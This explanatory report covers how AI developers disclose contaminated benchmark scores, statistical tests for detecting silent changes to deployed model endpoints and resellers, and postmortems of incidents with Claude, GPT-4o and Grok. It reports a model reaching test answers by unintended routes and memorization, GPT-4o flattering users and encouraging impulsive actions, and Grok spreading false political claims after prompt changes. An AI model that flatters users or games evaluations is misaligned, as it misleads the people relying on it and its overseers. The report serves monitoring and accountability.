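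Developers can also correct a score after publishing it. After publishing Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, the web-search test, Anthropic improved its method of finding answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. The new method flagged three more answers from a single agent, which Anthropic marked wrong, lowering the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It also flagged 11 answers from a team of agents. Anthropic reran those problems with the leaks blocked, and the agents still solved eight. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, but marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it almost four times as much. Rerunning the affected items is therefore the better correction where possible. It isn't possible for memorized items, because the tester can't remove them from the model.

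A developer can report a separate score on the benchmark items that show no sign of memorization. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model compares each SWE-bench solution with the original human fix and estimates the probability that it was memorized. The developer then has to choose a cut-off for excluding solutions. A strict cut-off will also remove solutions that were not memorized, since a short fix may match the original because there is only one sensible way to write it. A loose cut-off will leave memorized solutions in the score. Publishing the score at several cut-offs would show how much the result depends on that choice.

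Developers sometimes report the conclusion of a contamination check without the numbers behind it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said in a footnote that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems as possibly memorized, and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held when those problems were excluded. Anthropic reported a score of 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro but did not identify the flagged problems or give the score without them. The footnote supports the claim that Opus 4.7 is better than Opus 4.6, but both models' scores could still be too high. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it drew attention to the memorization but did not say whether its own model showed the same signs.

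The strongest warning is to withdraw a score or a whole benchmark, as the developers of Soofi S did with their GPQA results and OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Cursor took a milder approach with Grok 4.5. It left CursorBench out of the results in its announcement, and said it had removed its own code from the data for future models and was preparing a larger update of the benchmark. Cursor later reported a score of 48.6% for Grok 4.7 on a newer version, CursorBench 4.1. This score can't be compared with the 73.4% that Fable 5.1 got on version 3.2.0.

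### Whether to publish an affected score

Publishing an affected score with a note gives readers more information than leaving it out. Readers can see the possible size of the problem, compare the score with results on other tests, and ask for a recount. If developers leave out doubtful scores, they could also use contamination as an excuse to drop tests on which their models did badly.

The argument against publishing a score with a caveat is that people will repeat the score without the caveat. Leaderboards usually list a model, a benchmark and a score, with no space for a caveat. Even one company's pages can differ on which results they include. Cursor explained in a footnote to its announcement why it had left out CursorBench, but its product page for Grok 4.5 describes a chart of results that includes CursorBench.

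A developer has a stronger case for publishing a score when it can estimate the effect of the exposure. It can then replace the original figure in the main table with a score on unaffected items, or a range, so that anyone who copies the table also copies the correction. If the developer can't estimate the effect, as Cursor said of Grok 4.5, a ranking that includes the score is likely to mislead people, and the developer can disclose the exposure without giving a number. A machine-readable disclosure form would help only if leaderboards displayed its entries beside the scores.

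### Duties and advice

The law requires some disclosure, but the rules mainly concern severe risks. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. The California law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The European code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the Act's binding requirements. McCaslin and colleagues describe tests of dangerous capabilities as a key component of the code.

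Under rules that require developers to assess severe risks, contamination could matter if it distorted a test of, say, knowledge about biological weapons. But those rules do not clearly require developers to tell customers that a mathematics or programming score may be inflated.

More specific guidance on contamination is advisory, not legally binding. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an analysis of cheating in tests of AI agents. As Angulo and colleagues describe it, the center distinguishes finding a solution from exploiting the grader, and covers answers left in the test environment and answers on the web. They also cite a May 2026 playbook in which OpenAI recommends that outside evaluators disclose the system they tested, its tools and harness, how they drew out its abilities, and how they checked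 that the results were valid.

Rao and colleagues, writing for the same US institute, argue for repeated testing after release. This is also advice, and it doesn't oblige a provider to tell customers when a model changes, so customers who need to know may have to test the endpoint themselves.

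## Statistical tests for a change in a deployed model

To check whether a provider has changed a model, a customer can send the same questions on two dates to the model's endpoint (the address where outside programs access it) and compare the answers. The answers would probably differ even if the model had stayed the same, so the customer needs to collect many answers on each date and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

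### Why identical requests get different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate. Before writing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The server turns these into probabilities using

P(i) = exp(z_i/T)/Σ exp(z_j/T),

where z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance, with logits of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the server picks the first 73% of the time. At 0.1, it does so 99.995% of the time, and at 0 it always takes the token with the highest logit.

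A model's answers can vary even at temperature 0, because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that rounding alone doesn't explain why a model's answers vary, since a machine that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same errors every time. The order changes because servers process customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can affect how the hardware groups its sums. A customer's result may therefore depend on how busy the server is.

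Factors other than batching can also make a model's output vary for the same request. Servers often store their computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it, which changes how many tokens they process in one pass. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this effect with requests sent one at a time, so that other customers' requests could not interfere. Providers also spread requests over different machines. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that the log probabilities of the possible first tokens kept fluctuating around their averages.

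These fluctuations are usually small. But if two tokens are almost tied, a small shift can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer continues from a different word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that the shifts in probability may also matter at higher temperatures, where deliberate sampling hides them.

### Comparing two sets of completions

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares an endpoint's answers with a reference set. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. A reference set generated from a model's published weights can show whether a provider has altered an open model, and one collected earlier from the same endpoint can show whether the endpoint has drifted.

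Their test needs a measure of similarity between two answers, called a kernel. They count the positions at which the two answers have the same token. The distance between the sets, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is then

mean similarity within set 1 + mean similarity within set 2 − 2 × mean similarity between the sets.

Suppose a model completes "The bank has offices…" with "in the north" and "in the south" in March, and with "near the coast" and "near the north" in June. The two March answers have the same word in two positions, and so do the two June answers. The four pairs of one March and one June answer match in 1.25 positions on average. The distance is the sum of the two within-month averages minus twice the cross-month average, or 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5. If the model had not changed, the three averages would tend to be equal and the distance would be close to zero. A permutation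 test gives the p-value by shuffling the answers between the two months.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked five open models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text. With an average of ten continuations per snippet, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been watermarked or quantized (stored with fewer digits per weight to save money). Power was much lower against the mildest change, storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32. The test also detected more than half of the models fine-tuned for one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test used Wikipedia text.

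"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports that 11 of 31 endpoints failed when tested in summer 2024. Nine companies ran the endpoints, which served Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. The false-positive rate was at most 1%, so fewer than one failure would be expected by chance. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than $1.

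A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, yet its endpoints passed every test. (The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.) Most providers return text rather than separate tokens, so the researchers had to compare characters, which lowered the test's power.

An auditor who can run the reference model locally can also use its token probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes one such method, the rank-based uniformity test. For each prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the endpoint and about 100 from the reference model, then ranks the endpoint's answer among them by the probability the reference model assigns to its tokens. If the endpoint is serving the reference model, its answers should fall evenly across the ranks. Auditors can't use this method for closed models.

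### Tracking the log probabilities of one token

Text reveals only which token the server picked. Some endpoints also return the logprobs of the likeliest candidates, which contain much more information. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output and record these logprobs. They repeat the request several times in each of two periods and average each token's logprob within each period. Their statistic is

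S = (1/n) × Σ |average logprob in period 1 − average logprob in period 2|,

where the sum runs over the n tokens that appeared in either period. If three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in March and −0.52, −1.10 and −3.30 in June, S is (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.30)/3, or 0.14. When a token is missing from one response's list, they give it the lowest logprob on that list. A permutation test shows whether random fluctuation could produce so large an S.

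To compare methods, they built TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered models. It takes an open model and makes 58 variants by fine-tuning it on between one and 512 examples, setting some of its weights to zero, or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested each method with ten answers per prompt from the original and ten from the variant:

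| Method | Prompts | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | The letter "x" | 91.5% (86.4–95.8%) | $0.14 |
| Small MMLU test | 100 algebra questions | 87.8% (80.2–94.4%) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 text snippets | 67.0% (61.2–73.1%) | $146 |

The costs are at GPT-4.1's prices for sending each prompt once an hour, so a set of ten answers takes ten hours to collect. A tester who wanted ten new answers every hour would pay ten times as much, which for logprob tracking would still be less than $2 a year.

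The difference in cost is more certain than the difference in accuracy, since the accuracy intervals for logprob tracking and the MMLU test overlap widely. Logprob tracking is more clearly better at detecting very small changes. It reached an AUROC of 90% when about one weight in 1,000 was set to zero, while the MMLU test needed about one in 16 and model equality testing about half. Model equality testing looks so much worse here partly because many of these changes are far smaller than the quantization and watermarking in Gao and colleagues' simulations. All three methods struggled to detect training with small adapters. One step of such training changed the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

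The main obstacle is that many endpoints don't return logprobs. Of the 710 endpoints that responded to the researchers' requests on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, only 164 (23%) returned them. A provider could also recognize the prompt "x" and always answer it with the old model, though the tester could switch to other prompts.

The researchers then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, but at least 80% of the endpoints served such models, so this doesn't show that providers change open models much more often than closed ones. OpenAI's 19 endpoints provide better evidence, as they had no suspected changes in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. At the overall rate, they would have had about six.

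Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes to a model when its endpoint returns only text. The method uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied or nearly tied as the model's top choice for the first token of its response. At a low temperature, a tiny change to the model can break the tie and make the server return the same token every time.

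Suppose an update raises one token's logit by 0.01. The table shows how often the server picks that token before and after the update, if it was tied with its only rival or already ahead by 1:

| Temperature | Tied: before and after | Ahead by 1: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0%, 50.2% | 73.1%, 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50.0%, 52.5% | 99.995%, 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50.0%, 73.1% | 100%, 100% |
| 0.001 | 50.0%, 99.995% | 100%, 100% |

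For two candidate tokens, the researchers' measure of how easy a change is to detect, a squared signal-to-noise ratio, reduces to

p(1 − p) × δ²/T²,

where p is the probability of one token, δ is how far the change moves the gap between the two logits, and T is the temperature. If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at ¼, so cutting the temperature to a tenth makes the measure 100 times as large. If one token is ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero faster than 1/T² grows, and the change becomes impossible to see.

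Rounding and the random fluctuations described above make exact ties common, although in theory they should almost never happen. To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those whose first token varies. The tester then collects 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts, and later checks the endpoint by collecting three new answers to each.

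The simplest rule would be to raise an alarm whenever a token appears in only one of the two sets. With only three new answers, this would cause many false alarms, since a prompt with two equally likely tokens gives the same token three times in a row 25% of the time. In their experiments, the researchers instead measured how much the tokens' shares had changed and averaged this over the five prompts.

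On an expanded TinyChange with nine models, border-input tracking had an AUROC of 90% at a cost of $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the best other method that needs only text, a temperature-0 version of model equality testing, reached 61%, and it needed $67 a year to reach 88%. The $2.20 is not directly comparable with the $0.14 for logprob tracking, because it pays for 15 answers an hour instead of one.

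The researchers found at least one border input at 73–78% of the 131 live endpoints they tested, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they included models that reason before answering. They excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the success rate for the most expensive models is unknown. The method also failed at two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token.

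In a separate experiment, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which the provider's public changelog confirms. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate logprob tracking found, but the estimate is based on only eight changes and the endpoints were different. They counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then stayed far from it for at least four. This rule excludes most random blips, but also any fault the provider fixed within a few days.

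### Testing resellers

Resellers offer access to many companies' models and can save money by secretly serving a cheaper model than the customer requested. Miao, Huang and colleagues published a test for this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026). They ask a model to choose from a short list of items, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have characteristic preferences, even when told to choose at random.

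The tester first collects 1,000 answers to each of five such prompts from an endpoint known to serve the right model. An audit then takes 50 answers per prompt from the reseller, or 250 requests. A chi-squared test compares how often each option appears in the two sets, giving one p-value per prompt. The tester combines these using

C = (1/5) × Σ tan(π(0.5 − p)) and combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(C)/π.

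If the five p-values are 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, C is about 63.5 and the combined p-value is 0.005. One prompt on which the models clearly differ is therefore enough to detect a change, even if there is no evidence of a difference on the other four.

The researchers tried this on 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They tested all 240 ways of serving one model in place of another, running each 1,000 times. The average p-value was about 0.5 to 0.6 when the advertised model answered and mostly between 0.0001 and 0.001 when another did. The hardest substitution to detect, Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, averaged 0.005. For the four models whose costs they calculated, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

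These were controlled trials, not audits of live resellers. Every substitute was a different model, so the results don't show whether the test would detect a quantized copy of the correct model. The test can also reject an honest reseller that uses different settings. When the researchers added a neutral system prompt or shortened the maximum length of an answer, the test wrongly rejected Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of audits. When they added instructions about the style or format of answers, it rejected DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of audits, although the model was the same.

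*KBF* (2026) describes another reseller test, which uses questions at the limit of a model's knowledge. The test detected all 155 substitutions and did not reject any of the 16 endpoints that served the right model. With only 16 controls, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 17%.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three live services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without the developers' authorization, testing eight models on each. LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that matches an endpoint's answers to the closest model in its reference set, matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) to a model other than the one advertised. The paper also used model equality testing on up to four benchmarks for each endpoint. By a count of the published results, this test found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons, where about three would be expected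 by chance.

The researchers tested both methods on endpoints they had set up themselves. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing had a similar false-positive rate, 4.7%, but missed 18.7% of substitutions.

Some resellers were therefore very probably not providing what they advertised, but four of the 11 mismatches may be errors by LLMmap. In those four, the program's closest match was a larger or newer model than the one the customer had paid for, such as GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini. A reseller that wanted to cut costs would have little reason to make that switch.

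A match can also be misleading. LLMmap identified the model at all three resellers as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model scored about 37% on the medical test MedQA through the resellers and 84% through Google's own service. The resellers might have changed the settings, cut answers short or served a different model that LLMmap can't distinguish from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Asking whether a chosen behaviour has changed

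None of these tests can identify the cause of a difference. A test result means the same thing whether the provider retrained the model, replaced its hardware or added a line to the system prompt. Testers can also cause a difference by changing their own set-up. Finding the cause usually requires information from the provider.

A detected difference also does not show that anything important has changed. At one endpoint with a suspected change, the logprobs stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial update to how the software converts tokens into text. Gao and colleagues compared the distances between endpoints with the differences in their HumanEval scores and found that one explained only about 39% of the variation in the other.

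*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses whether a change is important by testing a single trait, such as how toxic a model's answers are. The tester sets a tolerance, ε, and chooses a program that scores each answer from 0 to 1. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the old and new models' scores is at most ε, so the test allows for small changes.

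The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The tester starts with an imaginary $1. For each new prompt, a small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, bets on how the two models' scores will differ. The tester's wealth is then multiplied by

(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score))/exp(ε),

where φ is the network's output. If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every prompt and declare a change as soon as the wealth reaches $20, while keeping the false-positive rate at 5% or less. For a 1% rate, the target would be $100.

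Suppose the network bets well enough that φ(old score) − φ(new score) is 0.05 for every prompt. With no tolerance, the wealth grows by 5% with each prompt and passes $20 after 62 prompts. With ε = 0.02, it grows by 2.9% and takes 105 prompts to pass $20. With ε = 0.05, it slowly shrinks and the test never raises an alarm.

To try the test without a tolerance, the researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and the most altered ones sooner. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

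The tolerance ε is hard to interpret directly, so it was calibrated against familiar changes. Changing the sampling settings of Llama 3 moved its toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038. With ε set to that distance, the test consistently detected five versions of the model fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, all of which had become more toxic. The most toxic version, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less often.

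For translation, they set the tolerance to the distance produced by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. They then replaced Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a much better translator, and the test detected the switch in nearly all runs after 100 prompts.

This test produces a more useful result than logprob tracking, but only about the trait the tester chose. A provider could make a model worse at arithmetic without affecting the result of a toxicity test. The test would also probably miss a change that affects only rare prompts, such as those containing a hidden trigger phrase. It also requires the old model's answers, so a customer has to save them before the provider changes the model.

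### Testing again and again

A customer who tests an endpoint every hour runs 8,760 tests a year and, at a 5% threshold, should expect about 438 false alarms even if the model never changes. If the tests are independent, 71% of days will have at least one false alarm.

One remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) use it in *You've Changed* when they compare many features of a model's writing at once, such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary. For a year of hourly tests, the corrected threshold would be 0.05/8,760, or about 0.000006. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year at or below 5%, but it makes small changes much harder to detect. A permutation test would also need at least 175,199 shuffles to produce a p-value that low.

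In their live monitoring, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues calculated S every hour for each endpoint's latest 24 responses and the 24 before them. They recorded a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. This high threshold should produce few false alarms even at an unstable endpoint, but without confirmed changes they could not measure its error rate. The rule also detects only abrupt changes, because a model that drifts slowly over several weeks will look almost the same from one day to the next.

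Both remedies test each hour separately, so they don't combine evidence across hours. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection instead. The tester keeps a running measure W of the evidence of a change and raises an alarm the first time W exceeds a limit b. Raising b reduces false alarms but delays detection of a real change.

A classic version, the CUSUM chart, adds up how far each reading exceeds an allowance and resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative. Suppose S is normally about 0.10, the allowance is 0.15 and the limit is 0.55. On a normal day the total stays near zero. If an update raises S to 0.25, the total grows by 0.10 an hour and passes the limit in the sixth hour, even though no single reading would have looked alarming.

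*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring service that accumulates evidence much as the betting test does. Every few hours, the service sends 800 short requests to an endpoint, converts the answers into embeddings and compares them with a baseline set. A permutation test gives a p-value, which the service converts into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. One standard conversion is 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.01 into 5 and 0.25 into 1. If the comparisons are independent, the tester can multiply the e-values and raise an alarm when the product reaches 20. Comparisons with a single baseline are not fully independent, because an unusual baseline affects all of them, so multiplying their e-values can overstate the evidence.

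The researchers tested the service by altering a model they hosted. The service detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the first check after each change. It needed 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. After each alarm, the service uses the latest answers as its new baseline, so one lasting change should cause only one alarm.

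That approach assumes an endpoint is stable between changes, which isn't always true. In November 2025, the service monitored several providers of the open model Kimi K2. It found no changes at the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, but raised an alarm at almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint. A provider that spreads requests over different kinds of hardware could produce this pattern without updating the model. A tester can reduce such alarms by collecting the baseline over several days, so that it includes the endpoint's routine variation, but the test will then be less sensitive to small changes.

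## Incidents in which deployed models changed

Providers can often find the cause of a change that outsiders can only detect. Between February 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (which develops the chatbot Grok) published explanations of ten changes that had made their models behave worse. Only one was an update to a model's weights. The others affected the software, settings or instructions around the model.

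### Three bugs in serving Claude

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse, and late that month Anthropic opened an investigation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the complaints to three bugs, none of which altered the models' weights.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could handle a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished on its own platforms by 16 September. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a customer who tested the model through Google would almost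 certainly have found nothing wrong.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This is much higher than the share of requests affected because people send many messages. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one error. In practice, follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had long runs of bad answers while others had none.

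The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic installed on servers with Google's TPU chips on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. The company has not published the share of requests affected.

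The third bug sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. Before picking a token, Anthropic's servers discard the unlikely ones, typically keeping a group whose probabilities add up to 99% or 99.9%. To find the likeliest tokens quickly, the servers used an approximate search. If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4% and the search misses the first, the server will pick the second 60% of the time and the third 40% of the time.

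Anthropic had patched a related problem in December 2024. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token sometimes disappeared. In late August 2025, engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the patch, unaware that it had also been hiding the fault in the approximate search. This fault occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and turning on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, the latter after noticing user reports consistent with the bug. It later switched to an exact search.

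### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs

Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that makes a syntax error can read the error message, correct the line and still pass the benchmark's tests, so its score stays the same even though a user would have noticed the extra steps.

An average score also dilutes a fault that affects few requests. Suppose Sonnet 4 solved 80% of a benchmark's items on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, its score would fall by 0.16 points, which no ordinary benchmark could detect. At the 16% peak, which lasted only an hour, it would fall by 3.2 points. The paired test on 500 items described at the beginning would detect that drop only about 40% of the time.

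Even a very large benchmark won't reveal a routing error if its requests bypass the routing. Anthropic ran regular evaluations but has since promised to run them continuously on its production systems to catch such errors. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

Anthropic's early notices understated the problem. On 9 September, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted a notice that described the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests as "a small percentage" and listed two issues as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the second issue in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025). It published the figures of 16% of requests and 30% of Claude Code users in its full account on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug began.

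### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o's weights in ChatGPT that unintentionally made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

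Before the release, OpenAI's benchmarks and behaviour tests generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares the results with the old one. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the researchers' term for this flattery, and it went ahead because of the A/B test results.

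That trial was not an independent check on the training, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the rewards. A model trained to get approval will tend to score well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its advice is good.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a provider gives a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, OpenAI had used the name GPT-4o for the old model, the new one, the new one with a changed system prompt, and the old one again. A customer who tested GPT-4o only on the Wednesdays before and after the update would have missed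 these changes.

OpenAI doesn't say how many people were affected. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them would have used this model. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, allow behaviour problems to block a launch, and announce even subtle updates. It had expected users to barely notice this update and had not announced it proactively.

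### Grok's changing instructions

Grok answers questions in public on the social network X, so users can quickly compare its replies. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts how users discovered in February 2025 that an update to Grok's system prompt had briefly stopped it from naming Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI reversed the change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without approval.

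The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorization, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that for several hours Grok answered unrelated questions with false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, and that users noticed. xAI then began publishing its system prompts and said it would set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Grok had also questioned the Holocaust death toll, but The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same change was the cause.

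In July 2025, Grok posted racist replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, had reported on 8 July that users linked its change of tone to a new instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI later said instead that it had accidentally restored old instructions when it updated other code that feeds into Grok, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, removed the old code and rebuilt the system.

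The July case exposes a gap in the remedy adopted in May. If other software can add instructions when it assembles a request, a published prompt may not be the full text that the model receives. xAI's accounts are less detailed than the other two companies'. In the statements quoted in these reports, xAI doesn't say what share of replies was affected or explain how someone could alter the live prompt without approval twice in about three months.

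### Claude Code in spring 2026

The best-documented case from 2026 also began with complaints. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported growing anger among users about Claude's performance. Cherny, who heads Claude Code, pointed to two changes to Claude Opus 4.6. The model had been deciding how much to reason about each task since February, and Anthropic had lowered the default effort in March. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* listed the lower default effort and two other causes, but did not list the February change.

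Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In its own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. A message in the product explained the change, and later notices reminded users that they could switch back, but most stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

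The second cause was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic missed the bug in code reviews, automated tests and internal use. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

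The third cause was an instruction added to the system prompt on 16 April to use at most 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. With that many comparisons, one small drop could be due to chance, but its appearance in both models makes this less likely. Removing a line also has almost no downside.

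None of the three changes affected customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API, so by the definition of drift used here, Opus 4.6 drifted for Claude Code users but not for API users. Anthropic did not say what share of users was affected. It reset all subscribers' usage limits and promised to have more of its staff use the public version and to test every system prompt change more broadly.

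### Checks that could have caught each change

| What changed | Case | Time until fix or reversal | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days | Repeated test requests through the production system, with results grouped by server |
| Serving software | Stray characters from Claude | 8 days | A scan of answers for unexpected alphabets and syntax errors |
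| Serving software | Claude's likeliest token dropped | 9 to 18 days, depending on the model | Comparison of the fast search with an exact one at many batch sizes |
| Serving software | Grok's old instructions restored | 16 hours | A record of the full text sent to the model |
| Weights | GPT-4o's flattery | About 5 days | A sycophancy test on the old and new versions |
| System prompt | Grok, February and May | Brief; several hours | Required approval, then fixed questions after each edit |
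| System prompt | Claude Code's word limits | 4 days | A wide set of evaluations with and without the new line |
| Product setting | Claude Code's default effort | 34 days | A benchmark run at the default setting |
| Product software | Claude Code's lost reasoning | 15 days | A long test session with a pause of over an hour |

The choice of questions matters as much as how often a tester asks them. Almost any fixed set would have exposed Grok's May fault, because Grok raised South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Testers would have found the February change only by asking who spreads misinformation. The statistical tests that send short prompts to an endpoint would probably have detected GPT-4o's new weights, if OpenAI had served them there, but not that the model had become sycophantic. Those tests could not have detected the Claude Code faults, because the endpoint behaved normally.

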